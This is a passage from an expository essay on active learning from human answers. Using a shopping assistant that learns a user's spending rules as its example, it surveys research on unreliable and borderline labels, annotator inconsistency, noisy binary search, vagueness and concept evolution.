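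Questions about purchases, like questions about images, can be impossible to answer meaningfully. Suppose the user allows a half-kilo bag of coffee and refuses a phone, and the assistant searches for the boundary by changing the coffee's attributes one at a time to those of the phone. It will eventually ask about half a kilo of electronics with a best-before date.

The search also asks most of its questions where people cannot answer reliably. Suppose they can recognise the digit reliably only in the outer 30 per cent of the line at each end. Whatever they answer, the first, third and fourth questions fall in the blurred stretch between. The procedure cannot reveal this, because each answer only selects one half of the remaining line and so cannot contradict another. After ten questions the search reports a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length, and it would do so even if people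 answered at random for every blurred image.

### Four ways a question can fail

A borderline case may have no label. For example, the assistant might ask the user with a limit of $300 for groceries and $80 for gifts about a $120 food hamper that the family would share with a visiting aunt. The hamper is partly groceries and partly a gift, and the user has never had to decide which limit applies. If they decide now, they are adding to their rule, but the assistant will record the answer as if the rule had always covered hampers.

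Other questions have a correct answer, but the user lacks a fact needed to work it out. Suppose a vegetarian user wants nothing made from animals, and the assistant asks whether sweets coloured with E120 are acceptable. The user's rule forbids them, because E120 is a red dye made from insects, but a user who doesn't know this may well say yes.

Sometimes the description of a case leaves out the fact that would decide it. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim imagine a learner that asks whether "running" is a verb in the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team". It is a verb if Tom is on his way back, but not if running back is his position, and a teacher who has only the sentence can't tell which is meant. "May I buy a $30 jacket?" has the same gap if the user would allow the jacket for a child who has outgrown the last one but not for an adult who already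 has four.

A question may also describe a case that could never occur. The assistant asked earlier about buying the usual coffee from an unfamiliar seller, to find out whether the seller matters. If the coffee is the usual shop's own brand, no other seller stocks it. The user may still have a good answer, as they may about three unapproved emails in a row. But they may also refuse because the offer sounds like a fraud, and the assistant would then conclude that every purchase requires a familiar seller.

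Adding detail would fix the question about the jacket, and looking up the dye would fix the one about the sweets. Checking shop catalogues would stop the assistant from asking about the coffee. None of these steps would settle the question about the hamper, which somebody has to decide.

Constructed cases are less of a problem when the oracle is an experiment. Ross King and colleagues built the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system, to work out what particular yeast genes do. It chose a yeast strain with a gene missing and a mixture of nutrients, ran the experiment, and recorded whether the yeast grew. The combination has a result whether or not anyone finds it natural. According to the survey by Settles, this approach cost a third as much in materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random. The result can still depend on something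 missing from the description, such as a temperature that nobody recorded. But as long as the researchers fix in advance how much growth counts, the experiment can't lack an answer in the way the hamper does.

### Learning from an oracle with gaps

Theorists responded by weakening the oracle and working out what a learner could still guarantee. Angluin and Slonim let the oracle answer "I don't know" as well as yes or no. Each possible case has probability p of getting this reply, and the outcome is fixed, so asking again gives the same answer. All the oracle's other answers are correct, including those to equivalence queries.

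They apply this to rules made of alternatives, each a list of required attributes. For these rules, Angluin's original method removes attributes from an allowed purchase one at a time. Suppose the user allows anything returnable, and the assistant starts from coffee that is returnable, a repeat item and from a familiar seller. The assistant asks about a new kind of coffee, then about an unfamiliar seller, and the user answers "I don't know" both times. The original method cannot continue. The revised method then removes two attributes at once and asks about a new, returnable coffee from an unfamiliar seller. A "yes" also answers the two earlier questions, because under a rule of this kind, adding an attribute never turns an allowed purchase into a forbidden one.

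If the learner tries removing up to d attributes, and at least d + 1 of them are unnecessary, then at least

2^(d+1) − 2

of the purchases it can ask about are allowed. It stops too early only if the oracle is unsure about all of them. For d = 3 that means fourteen purchases, and with p = ½ the chance that fourteen given questions all go unanswered is 1 in 16,384. With p at ½ or less, the expected number of queries grows in proportion to mn² for m alternatives and n attributes, while equivalence queries alone would take exponential time. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, show that learning stays efficient even if the oracle answers only a small fraction of the membership queries, so long as the fraction shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

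The weak point is the assumption that a coin flip decides which questions the teacher can't answer. Angluin and Slonim say that random gaps are much easier to analyse, but that a teacher might more naturally be unsure near the border of the concept. When gaps are random, the learner can fill them by asking neighbouring questions. That may not work with a user who is torn about one phone for a teenager, because they are probably torn about similar phones too.

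Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues let an adversary choose which membership queries to interfere with. The adversary can only withhold answers to *limited* membership queries, but it can give false answers to *malicious* ones. Repeating a question doesn't help, because the oracle always gives the same reply. The learner's running time may grow polynomially with L, a bound on the number of affected cases plus their total length. Equivalence queries are still answered correctly.

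On these terms a learner can still identify finite automata efficiently, even from malicious answers. An oracle that is wrong about a few strings gives the same answers as a truthful oracle for the user's rule plus a short list of exceptions, and an automaton of moderate size can represent that modified rule. This would help with the hurried user who wrongly said "no" to "aas", provided that their counterexamples were right. It would help less with a user who is unsure about thousands of cases, because L would be very large.

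How a learner treats unanswered cases also depends on the standard of success. In the "nonstrict" version of the model, the final rule may classify them either way, because if nobody can classify a blur, it doesn't matter how the learner does. That is reasonable for a program that reads digits, but an assistant could use the same freedom to buy the hamper. Angluin and colleagues also describe a model by Frazier and colleagues in which the learner has to reproduce the gaps in the answers. If a user can't choose between a $50 limit and an $80 limit, the learner's rule should mark purchases up to $50 as allowed, those above $80 as forbidden, and those in between as undecided. An assistant could use that rule to decide when not to buy.

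In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) assume that queries near the boundary may get wrong answers, as Lang and Baum had found, but that ordinary cases don't come from that region. The learner therefore doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary runs. With this assumption they extend Baum's algorithm to concepts enclosed by two flat boundaries. The assumption suits digits, since people rarely write something halfway between a 5 and a 7. It suits price limits less well, because shops sell plenty of things that cost slightly more or slightly less than a user's limit.

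### Staying close to real cases

Another repair restricts the questions instead of changing the oracle. In *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) let the learner ask only about cases that differ from a randomly drawn real case in at most r attributes. In their example, a learner predicts a diagnosis from patient records. A record it makes up from scratch may be gibberish to a doctor, but a real record with a few entries changed will probably still make sense.

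A learner can gain a lot from changing just one attribute of a real case. Suppose a label depends on whether an odd number of certain attributes are present, and the learner has to find out which attributes count. Changing one attribute flips the label exactly when that attribute counts, so the learner can test them one by one. The same problem is notoriously hard when the learner has only random examples, some with wrong labels.

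If r may grow with the logarithm of the number of attributes, Awasthi and colleagues can also efficiently learn decision trees of logarithmic depth, which are flow charts with few questions on any path. This guarantee requires a *locally smooth* distribution, meaning that

D(x) / D(x′) ≤ α

whenever x and x′ differ in one attribute, where D gives the frequency of a case and α is a constant. With α = 10, a case three changes away from a real one is at most a thousand times rarer. The own-brand coffee violates the condition for every α, because a single change turns a weekly purchase into one that never happens. The theory therefore doesn't show that local questions avoid impossible cases. It assumes that one or two changes never produce any.

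Local questions are also less powerful than unrestricted ones. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, cite a proof that many classes, including finite automata, remain hard to learn with local membership queries. They also propose a local equivalence query, which asks whether a rule is right about everything within a certain distance of a real case. A user would probably find this easier than judging the whole rule, but to be sure of a "yes" they would still have to consider everything nearby.

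Bary tested a variant of local queries on people. Crowd workers who classified the sentiment of tweets also supplied information similar to what one-change queries would reveal, and the learner got better results from fewer examples. The workers didn't need to be experts. But their task was easier than Lang and Baum's, and the result doesn't show how reliably people label constructed tweets.

### How to record "I don't know"

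Suppose the user's rule is "anything up to $50", and the assistant forwards a listing from the usual shop for a new kind of biscuit, priced at 1,800 yen. The assistant has converted the price to $12, but the user hasn't and replies "I don't know". It is sensible for the assistant not to buy the biscuits, but it shouldn't record a "no", because that would eliminate the true rule, just as the accidental refusal of the tea did. The assistant has to keep the decision about the purchase separate from the evidence about the rule. L* could not do this when the language model answered "unsure".

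An answer of "I don't know" doesn't show that the boundary is close either. The biscuits are $38 under the limit, and the sweets with E120 are nowhere near it, because the vegetarian would refuse them at any price. The inference fails even for images, since a picture made of random pixels is as hard to label as the blur between a 5 and a 7. Most possible images look like random pixels, so a learner that responded to "I don't know" by asking more questions nearby would mostly collect more of them.

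A person who cannot answer a question now may be able to answer it later, but a learner that treats the gap as permanent would never ask again. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* models people who pass on difficult questions until they have seen enough to decide. It shows that active learning still works with such people but needs more queries, and that the number depends on when they become able to decide.

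### Cases written by a language model

A language model can describe a new case in words instead of averaging two existing ones. If the assistant has it invent a purchase on which two rules disagree, the result will probably read like a shop listing. This makes the question easier to understand, but there is no blur to warn the person that it may be unanswerable. Angluin and Slonim's sentence about Tom, for example, is natural English but doesn't settle whether "running" is a verb.

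For example, the assistant might ask, "May I order a 500 g refill of your usual coffee from a new seller for $14, with free returns?" The user is unlikely to check whether anyone makes such a refill. If they say yes, the assistant has a label for an imaginary product, which does no harm if the user's reasons also apply to real products. But they may have agreed only because of the free returns, which perhaps no seller offers on opened coffee.

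Missing details are harder to notice. A user who reads about "a jacket" will picture a particular jacket for a particular person and answer about that, but the assistant doesn't know what they pictured. If the user pictures a different jacket another day, they could give the opposite answer without having changed their mind about either one.

The assistant can search for the real listing closest to the invented case and ask about that instead. Freund and colleagues also drew their questions from real unlabelled inputs, partly to avoid Lang and Baum's problem, and Bary calls this the most common response to it. Using real listings rules out impossible purchases, but the hamper, the sweets and the jacket could all be real listings. The closest listing also may not test the same thing as the invented case. If the closest match to the refill differs from the usual coffee in both price and seller,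 the assistant can't tell from a refusal which difference mattered.

Lang and Baum used images that were visibly strange, so their results don't show how often people have trouble judging fluent generated cases. A fair test would ask the same people about both real and generated purchases, and repeat some of the questions later. It would also have to offer "this couldn't happen" and "not enough information" as replies, since people given only "yes" and "no" will usually choose one.

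## How consistently people label borderline cases

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them again in a separate session. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with each other about borderline items such as bookends. They also changed their own answers about borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time, according to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

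### Two people, or one person twice

When two people disagree consistently, an assistant can still learn either person's rule. For example, the user might always allow gift cards while their partner always refuses them. But if the user allows gift cards on Monday and refuses them on Thursday, no fixed rule fits both answers.

Many experiments can't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the students' answers and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose along a smooth curve as items became more typical of the category. But a curve that pools many people's answers would look much the same if each student had a sharp boundary in a different place. The second session rules this out, because a student with a sharp and stable boundary would have given the same answers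 again.

Researchers who collect labels for machine learning rarely ask the same people to label the same items again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent people were with their own earlier labels. They then picked fifty texts for each of four tasks, all texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and asked crowd workers to label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen of the thirty people who started completed the study.

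| Task | Possible labels | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5 per cent of their labels. The result for offensive texts is close to the 74.5 per cent that *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports for hate speech. People are presumably more consistent about ordinary texts, but an active learner tends to pick the contested ones.

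Two workers disagreed on 33.3 per cent of texts, and a worker who relabelled texts after a fortnight disagreed with their own earlier labels on 25.8 per cent. If the workers had all shared the same tendencies and varied only at random, these two rates would have been the same. Workers' own inconsistency therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between them, and stable differences of opinion explain only about a quarter.

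Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that the two measures together would show why a text caused trouble. Where people disagree but each stays consistent, they probably hold different views. Where individuals also waver, the text may be ambiguous or difficult, or the workers careless. To test this, two specialists sorted the texts into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous. The specialists' own agreement was poor, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories did not explain either measure. A retest can show that someone wavers, but it doesn't give the reason. (One possible reason is concept evolution, which Kulesza and colleagues studied by retesting experts.)

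### Order and wording

An answer can also depend on the question before it. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley showed people coloured squares that changed step by step from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People switched to the new colour name early. The researchers had been looking for the reverse effect, hysteresis, in which people keep using the first name for longer than they otherwise would.

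Prices may not work like colours. If they do, an assistant that raised the price a little at a time would get its first "no" too soon and set the limit too low, while one that started with an expensive item and worked down would set it too high. Repeating the same sequence would repeat the error. Asking about prices in a mixed order would at least avoid approaching the limit steadily from one side.

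The wording of a statement also affects how people label borderline cases. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a police line-up of five men and had them mark statements about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell". Almost everyone said that the man of 6 feet 6 inches was tall. For the man of 5 feet 11 inches, 46.1 per cent marked "tall" as true and 44.7 per cent marked it as false. If students had treated "not tall" as the reverse of "tall", about 45 per cent would have marked it as true. Only 25 per cent did, while 44.7 per cent marked "tall and not tall" as true.

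The study had only one session, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds. It does show that rejecting a description is different from accepting its opposite. A user torn about a purchase might say no to both "May I buy this?" and "Should I rule this out?", so the assistant would record opposite labels depending on which question it asked.

### Three kinds of error

The effect of a wrong answer on a search depends on what kind of error it is.

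*Independent errors*, such as tapping the wrong button, occur at the same rate p for every case, and repeating a question gives the user a fresh chance to answer correctly.

*Boundary errors* become more common as cases approach the boundary, until "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Égré offers a model of vague judgment that explains this pattern. A person registers the size of something with some random noise and compares it with a personal criterion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematician Émile Borel had already proposed smooth curves for such judgments in 1907. With bell-shaped noise, the chance that the user allows a purchase at price x is

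P(yes) = Φ((c − x)/σ),

where c is the criterion, σ is the spread of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A case far below c almost always gets a "yes", and a case exactly at c gets one half the time. For a vague limit of this kind, c is the only boundary there is to find, and a "wrong" answer is one that the user would give less than half the time.

*Persistent errors* come back whenever the learner repeats the question. The vegetarian who doesn't know what E120 is will approve the sweets every time.

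Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works well against independent errors. If 20 per cent of answers are wrong, a majority of three is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time and a majority of five 5.8 per cent, and more repetitions can make the error rate as low as the learner wants. How much repetition reduces boundary errors depends on the case. The figures below are for a user whose criterion is $300 and whose noise has a spread of $20.

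| Price | Chance of the right answer | Answers needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $260 | 97.7% | 1 |
| $280 | 84.1% | 5 |
| $290 | 69.1% | 17 |
| $299 | 52.0% | about 1,700 |

Against persistent errors, repetition does nothing. It may even mislead, because the vegetarian's retest consistency on the sweets would be perfect.

Remembering an earlier answer can also make people repeat an error that would otherwise be independent each time. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that people became less consistent as the gap between sessions grew, from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. An assistant that repeats a question after a minute is probably testing whether the user remembers the first answer.

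A single retest score doesn't show which kind of error the learner is facing. If there are two labels and each answer is independently wrong with probability p, two answers about the same text differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The workers changed 25.6 per cent of their labels for offensive texts, which would fit an error rate of about 15 per cent on every text. It would fit about as well if they had guessed on half the texts and always given the same answer on the rest. Repeated questions would settle every label in the first case, but would leave the guessed labels unsettled in the second.

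### What independent errors cost

The binary search for a limit between $1 and $1,024 took ten questions. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, the chance that all ten are right is 11 per cent. If the assistant asked each question fifteen times and took the majority answer, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding the limit, but it would need up to 150 questions.

There is a more economical way, and information theory gives a benchmark for it. Picking one limit out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit, and errors use up part of it. The part they use up is the binary entropy of the error rate,

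H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the learner already knew the limit. Each question therefore provides at most 1 − H(p) bits, and the learner needs about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p))

questions. With no errors this is log₂ N, as before. With p at ½, each answer is a coin toss that provides no information, and the formula has no finite value.

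To get near this figure, the learner has to stop eliminating limits. *Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, describes a method by Horstein that keeps a probability for every possible boundary. Suppose the assistant knows that a fifth of answers are wrong, and the user says "no" to $513. Limits up to $512 now have a combined probability of 0.8, and higher limits have 0.2. The next question goes at the median of these probabilities, so the assistant asks about $321, whereas an ordinary binary search would ask about $257. If the "no" was a mistake, later answers can shift probability back to limits above $512. An assistant that worked this way could have recovered from the mistaken refusal of the $5 tea, provided it kept asking about new items.

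Castro and colleagues also give a proven bound for a slightly modified version. When the range has length 1, the average error after n questions is at most

2 · (½ + √(p(1 − p)))^(n/2).

The table compares the benchmark with the number of questions that, by this bound, is always enough to get the average error down to 1/1,024 of the range, or about a dollar.

| Error rate p | Bits per answer, 1 − H(p) | Benchmark for 1,024 limits | Enough according to the proven bound |
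|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 19 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 36 | 145 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 344 | 1,502 |

The bound is cautious, since ordinary binary search needs only ten questions in the case shown in the first row. In both columns, though, the number of questions rises slowly at first and then very steeply. At the 15 per cent error rate that would fit the offensive texts, the benchmark is 26 questions. An assistant that asks too often may also raise the error rate, since people who face many requests tend to stop reading them carefully.

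At any fixed error rate below ½, a learner that handles errors well needs exponentially fewer labels if it chooses the cases than if it gets random ones. Castro and colleagues asked 33 students to find the point on a range from spiky to smooth "alien eggs" where the hatchlings changed from mostly snakes to mostly birds. When few outcomes were misleading, students who chose which eggs to hatch did better than students who saw random eggs. When 40 per cent were misleading, choosing made no visible difference. Students who watched eggs chosen by the algorithm did better than those who made their own choices when many outcomes were misleading.

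### When errors grow towards the boundary

With boundary errors, the exponential saving disappears. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak calculate how much saving remains. They assume that at a distance t from the boundary, the chance of a right answer exceeds ½ by an amount proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, this advantage over a coin toss is the same at every distance, so the error rate is fixed. If κ is 2, the advantage is proportional to the distance, as in the bell-curve model close to the criterion. With a larger κ, answers stay close to a coin toss over a wider range around the boundary.

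The rates for a single limit follow from a short argument. Distinguishing a coin from one that is biased by b takes about 1/b² tosses. To tell which side of the boundary a case at distance t lies on, the learner therefore needs about 1/t^(2κ−2) answers. Turning this round, n well-chosen questions locate the boundary to within about

n^(−1/(2κ−2)).

A passive learner is also limited because only a share t of random cases fall that close to the boundary. With n random labels, it can therefore locate the boundary to within about n^(−1/(2κ−1)).

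For κ = 2, locating a limit ten times as precisely takes 100 times as many chosen questions or 1,000 times as many random labels. The table of repetitions showed the same hundredfold growth, from 17 answers at $290 to about 1,700 at $299. Choosing the cases still helps, but the advantage shrinks as κ increases because the two exponents move closer together.

### Is the most informative question the least reliable?

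These results seem to support a general argument against asking about borderline cases:

1. The learner gains most from a question on which its remaining rules are evenly divided.
2. As the learner narrows down the rules, such questions move towards the user's own boundary.
3. The user's answers are least reliable at that boundary.
4. The questions that look most informative are therefore the ones with the least reliable answers.

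The argument holds almost perfectly for a vague spending limit. The earlier binary search for a $300 limit began with questions about $513, $257, $385 and $321. A user with a spread of $20 has an 84 per cent chance of answering all four correctly, but only a 3 per cent chance of answering all six of the other questions correctly, which are about prices from $289 to $305.

The third premise has the best evidence, because the students mostly changed their minds about items of intermediate typicality. It can still fail for a particular user. For example, someone with a firm budget of $50 can easily decide whether a $49 order is acceptable.

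The second premise holds for a hypothesis class in which the remaining rules differ only in where they place one limit. But the question about the $5 tea split the assistant's rules evenly because they differed on whether new items are allowed, and the user found the answer obvious. With the ten yes/no attributes, every question might have an obvious answer too. Such questions don't get closer to a vague region as the assistant asks more of them.

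The first premise is true only if all answers are equally reliable. The learner's gain from a question equals its uncertainty about the answer minus the part of that uncertainty due to error. Suppose the assistant still has the twenty equally likely rules from the pool of six items, and the pool now includes a new $5 energy drink from the usual shop. The drink has the same features as the tea, so it splits the rules the same way, but the user is torn about letting a teenager have it. The error rates in this table are invented.

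| Item | Rules that allow it (of 20) | Error rate | Vote entropy (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Energy drink | 10 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Lamp | 2 | 2% | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Asking about the lamp, which most of the rules forbid, gives about thirteen times as much information as asking about the energy drink. So disagreement among the rules is a poor measure of how informative a question is when some answers are much less reliable than others, but this doesn't mean that informative questions are unreliable. The assistant still needs to know the error rates, which it could estimate roughly by repeating a few past questions.

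### Whether an exact boundary is worth finding

The six unreliable questions may not have been worth asking, since some philosophers think there is no answer to find in a vague region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of removing one head from a two-headed man. No analysis or inquiry can settle whether this is decapitation, because the question is incomplete. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose 1902 definition the encyclopedia also quotes, traced such uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language.

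The theory of *supervaluations*, which Alxatib and Pelletier explain, makes this more precise. A vague word has many acceptable sharp versions, such as cut-offs for "tall" at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A man of 185 centimetres is tall because he is tall on all of them, and a man of 179 is neither tall nor not tall because he is tall on some and not on others. These cut-offs closely resemble a version space with three rules left, except that the learner's rules are rival guesses, and a reliable answer eliminates some of them. The sharp versions of "tall" are all equally acceptable, so an answer about the man of 179 centimetres can't show that one of them was mistaken.

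According to the rival *epistemic* view, someone becomes tall at an exact height, but nobody can know what it is. The practical result for an assistant is similar, because a user can't report a limit they don't know.

There is also a practical reason not to seek a very precise limit, which doesn't depend on the philosophy. Suppose the assistant settles on $290 when the user's criterion is $300. It now refuses orders between the two, which the user would allow about 60 per cent of the time. Buying them would go against the user about 40 per cent of the time, so the wrong limit adds 20 percentage points of error on those orders, or 0.4 points overall if one order in fifty falls in that range. Settling on $299 would add only about a hundredth as much error, but reaching that precision takes about a hundred times as many questions. The user's answers change only gradually with price near the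 limit, which makes the limit hard to find but also means that small mistakes about it add little error.

This assumes that only the user's judgment matters. If an employer reimburses purchases up to exactly $300, wrongly treating a $301 purchase as reimbursable costs the full $301, however the user feels about it. The assistant could also look up the exact limit in the expenses policy.

### Comparisons, grades and bands

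Shah and colleagues used comparisons on the grounds that people make fewer mistakes with them. In the bell-curve model, whether they do depends on where the noise comes from. If the user is stricter on some days than others, this affects both options equally and a comparison cancels it out. But if each option separately strikes the user differently from day to day, a comparison contains the noise from both. With a spread of $20, the user would judge a single item $20 below the limit correctly 84 per cent of the time, but would correctly rank two items whose perceived costs are $20 apart only 76 per cent of the time.

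Comparisons are most useful when the learner doesn't know how the user ranks the cases, as with gifts of different kinds. They don't help with prices alone, because the assistant already knows that $280 is less than $299. Even when the learner has a ranking, the last membership queries in the search for the cut-off will still fall near the boundary.

Borel himself thought that a question such as whether something is a heap is badly put if it demands a yes or no. A graded answer lets the user give the strength of a judgment as well as its direction. Suppose the user could report how far above or below the limit each price felt. By Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely an answer locates an unknown quantity, such a report about a $300 item would be as informative as about 1.6 yes/no answers. At $260 it would be as informative as nearly eight, because the "yes" was almost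 certain in advance but the distance was not. Grades therefore add most at a moderate distance from the boundary, where they can point the learner towards it.

Real grades are cruder than this. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that people may interpret a scale in unintended ways, for example by reserving "completely true" for giants. Abercrombie and colleagues also cite a study in which people's ratings on a scale became less consistent as the time between ratings grew from minutes to days.

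Letting people abstain reveals less of their uncertainty than one might expect. Students in the line-up study could tick "can't tell", but only 9.2 per cent did so when asked whether the man of 5 feet 11 inches was tall. The rest were almost evenly split. A reviewer of the study suggested that people may see "can't tell" as an admission of failure.

The assistant could also stop searching once it has narrowed the limit to a range. After the first four questions in the search for the $300 limit, it knew that the limit lay between $257 and $320. It could ask again about $321, the only one of the four prices with a substantial risk of error. It could then leave the range undecided, as in the model by Frazier and colleagues, and check with the user about any price within it. This works well if few of the household's purchases fall in that range, but badly if most of its grocery orders come to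 about $290.

The assistant doesn't need a band if the user's limit is sharp. It can test this by asking about one price near each end of the band and repeating both questions a couple of weeks later, mixed in with others. If the answers change, answers to more questions between those prices will mostly reflect the user's mood. If they stay the same, the limit may be sharp enough to justify asking the last few questions, although the user could have made the same mistake twice.

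## When the question changes the concept

If a user's answers change after a couple of weeks, they may have been guessing both times, or they may have changed their mind about what the assistant should buy. The assistant's questions may be part of the reason, since someone who has never thought about refurbished phones has to start when asked about one. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's notion of a category while they label. Because of these changes, labels from different days can conflict even if the person made no mistake on either day.

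### One jar, two answers

Suppose the user allows a $6 jar of peanut butter in March and refuses the same jar in June. These two answers could have come about in at least four ways.

- **Random error.** The user meant to refuse in March and tapped the wrong button.
- **A change in the world.** In April a doctor found that the user's daughter is allergic to nuts. The rule was always to buy nothing that could make someone in the household ill, and peanut butter now falls on the other side of it.
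- **Discovery of an existing view.** The user has objected to palm oil for years. A question about biscuits in May made them realise that the objection covers peanut butter too. With a minute's thought in March, they would have refused.
- **Concept evolution.** In March the user had no view about sugar. After a dozen questions about cereal bars and spreads, they decided to choose anything with added sugar themselves.

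The March answer was wrong from the start if the user tapped the wrong button or overlooked the palm oil, but it was right at the time if the allergy or the new view about sugar explains the change. In the second case, it would be a mistake for an assistant to delete the answer as an error. Discovery and evolution are the hardest to tell apart because the difference depends on what the user would have said in March on reflection, which nobody asked them at the time.

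### Nine experts and 200 web pages

When people label many items twice, the direction of their changes gives a clue to whether their concept has shifted. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports a study in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times (standard deviation 6.8 points) and changed about 37 labels each. For six of the nine, a test of symmetry found a statistically significant imbalance in the direction of the changes.

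The test works because random errors have no preferred direction. If an expert's concept and error rates stay the same, a page is as likely to go from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". With two labels, b changes one way and c the other, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If 37 changes split 20 to 17, the result is 0.24, which chance could easily produce. A split of 25 to 12 gives 4.6, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. So six of the experts had probably shifted their standard as well as wavering. The other three may have shifted theirs too, since the test can't detect a shift in which a concept gains as many pages as it loses.

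The study can't show whether the labelling caused the shifts. Other experiences in the four weeks between sessions could have changed the experts' views, and some experts may have found that they had applied an existing view carelessly the first time.

### Moving a whole group of labels

In ordinary labelling, a person sorts items into fixed piles, such as "cat" and "not cat". If they decide halfway through that lions don't count as cats, they have to remember which earlier items were lions. *Structured labelling* lets them make and name groups inside each pile, such as one for lions. They can later move, merge or split groups, and moving a group relabels everything in it. In the assisted version, the software also recommends a group for a new item. The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* describes a way to do this by measuring how similar the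 item is to those already grouped.

According to Amershi, people revised their labels significantly more often with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling, and ended up with more consistent labels. They also preferred structured labelling. Revision can improve consistency because people who change their standard can update their earlier labels to match. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however. Someone who puts a web page in the wrong group early on may keep adding similar pages to it, and the software's recommendations could encourage that.

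Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a person who labels web pages about gardening, first including botanical gardens and later deciding to exclude them. Relabelling every such page would take a great deal of work. If the person had labelled botanical gardens as a separate sub-concept, they could exclude the whole group in one step, however many pages they had labelled. The extra labels are for the person's benefit and do not help the learning algorithm.

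Grouping saves work only if the user has already chosen the right groups. A user who has sorted purchases into groceries and gifts can change the rule for gifts in one step, but if they change their mind about second-hand goods, they have to go back through individual orders. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) has crowd workers create the groups instead. This costs more at first, but whoever commissioned the labels can then try different boundaries without collecting new data.

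### When the clear cases disappear

Concepts can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue, each for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6 per cent. By the last 200 dots, these students were more likely to call an in-between dot blue than they had been at the start. Students who kept seeing blue dots half the time showed no such change.

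Participants still widened the category of blue when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer. They also did so when they were told to stay consistent and the five most consistent were offered a $10 bonus. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed the category. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with threatening faces and with proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

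Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent of the series. Participants widened the category, as before, when they received no feedback, but narrowed it when the experimenters told them after each dot whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. A shopping assistant's user gets no such feedback, because nobody can tell them whether they have applied their own rule correctly.

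Neither experiment tested a series of mostly borderline cases, which an active learner tends to ask about. If people do try to balance their answers, their boundary should move towards the middle of the range they see. That would do little harm when the questions centre on the user's real boundary. The earlier binary search for a $300 limit, for example, got five yeses and five noes.

The risk is greater when the questions are not centred on the user's criterion. Suppose the criterion is $300, with the same $20 spread as before, but the assistant asks only about listings between $230 and $290. The user approves nearly all of them, starts to feel too lenient and becomes stricter. If their criterion falls to $280, the chance that they allow a $290 purchase drops from 69 to 31 per cent. If the assistant then repeated its questions, the answers would confirm the lower limit that its choice of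 listings had helped to create.

The size of this effect is unknown. A user who answers a few questions a week, and knows what $290 is worth to them, may be much more consistent than a student judging hundreds of dots. Mixing in clear cases might still help. Lyu and colleagues discuss doing this for medical images by adding cases with known answers to an expert's workload and giving feedback on those cases. They point out that this means more work and that nobody knows how well occasional feedback works. An assistant could, with less effort, show a few of the user's firm past decisions next to each new question.

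### Criteria that come from grading

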